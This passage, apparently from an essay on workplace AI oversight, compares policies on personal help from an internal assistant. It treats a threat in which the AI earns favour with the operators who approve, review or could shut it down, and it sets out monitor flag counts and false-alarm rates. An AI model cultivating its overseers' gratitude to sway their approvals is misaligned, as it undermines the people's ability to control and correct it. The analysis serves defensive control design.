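| Use of private accounts | Most likely | Less likely if the service is good | Least likely |

A ban on personal help is the clearest rule and needs the least judgement from a monitor. But about a tenth of the use of Microsoft's workplace assistant is personal, so a ban would turn ordinary behaviour into a breach. An engineer who asked one question about her son would have something to hide, the fifth stage of escalation, before the system had asked her for anything. If an employer chooses a ban, a first lapse should lead only to a reminder.

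Some staff would move to private accounts, which may reduce the risk from inducements. A public model on the engineer's own phone usually would not benefit from her approvals, unless it comes from the same developer and shares the internal system's aim. The greater risk is that she may paste confidential files into the private account. The employer would also lose its record of the conversation. A ban would not make a secret offer of help less tempting if only an internal model could give that help.

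Allowing personal help everywhere is the most convenient choice for staff, and it avoids arguments about whether a translated letter counts as work. It also requires the most intrusive monitoring. In the invented example, all 100,000 personal conversations would go through the monitor. Any session may mention an illness or a divorce, so a programmer who opens an old work session to trace a bug may learn about a colleague's marriage.

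Suppose a separate service handles 90 per cent of the personal conversations, leaving 10,000 in work sessions. With the same error rates, the first flag would produce about 100 false alarms, and about five would remain after the second sign. If all 10 inducements still happened in work sessions, the reviewer would get seven true cases and five false ones. Some inducements would probably move to the service along with the harmless conversations, so the real ratio of true to false cases would be lower.

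The service must not make it easier for an AI to win people over. Its model should have no information about what the operator approves, no way to make requests of the company and no way to pass information to the system she oversees. The model could be a good public one, or an internal one used through the kind of go-between described earlier for offering help openly. The service's records should be separate from the work recordings, and a reviewer should be able to open them only for a specific reason, such as an unexplained approval.

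On balance, the separate service looks best for operators who approve, review or could shut down the system. Other operators could get personal help everywhere, and the employer could leave their personal conversations unsearched, which would protect most of the staff's health data. However, an engineer promoted to approver may already be grateful for a year of personal help, given in conversations the employer would have promised not to search. The employer could ask her to report any major help when she takes the post.

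The service also has to be easy to reach. If using it requires a form and a day's wait, the engineer will ask about her son in a work session, as she did before. The work system should answer such a question with a link to the service and then return to the task, except in an emergency. If she writes that her son can't breathe, it should tell her at once to call an ambulance.
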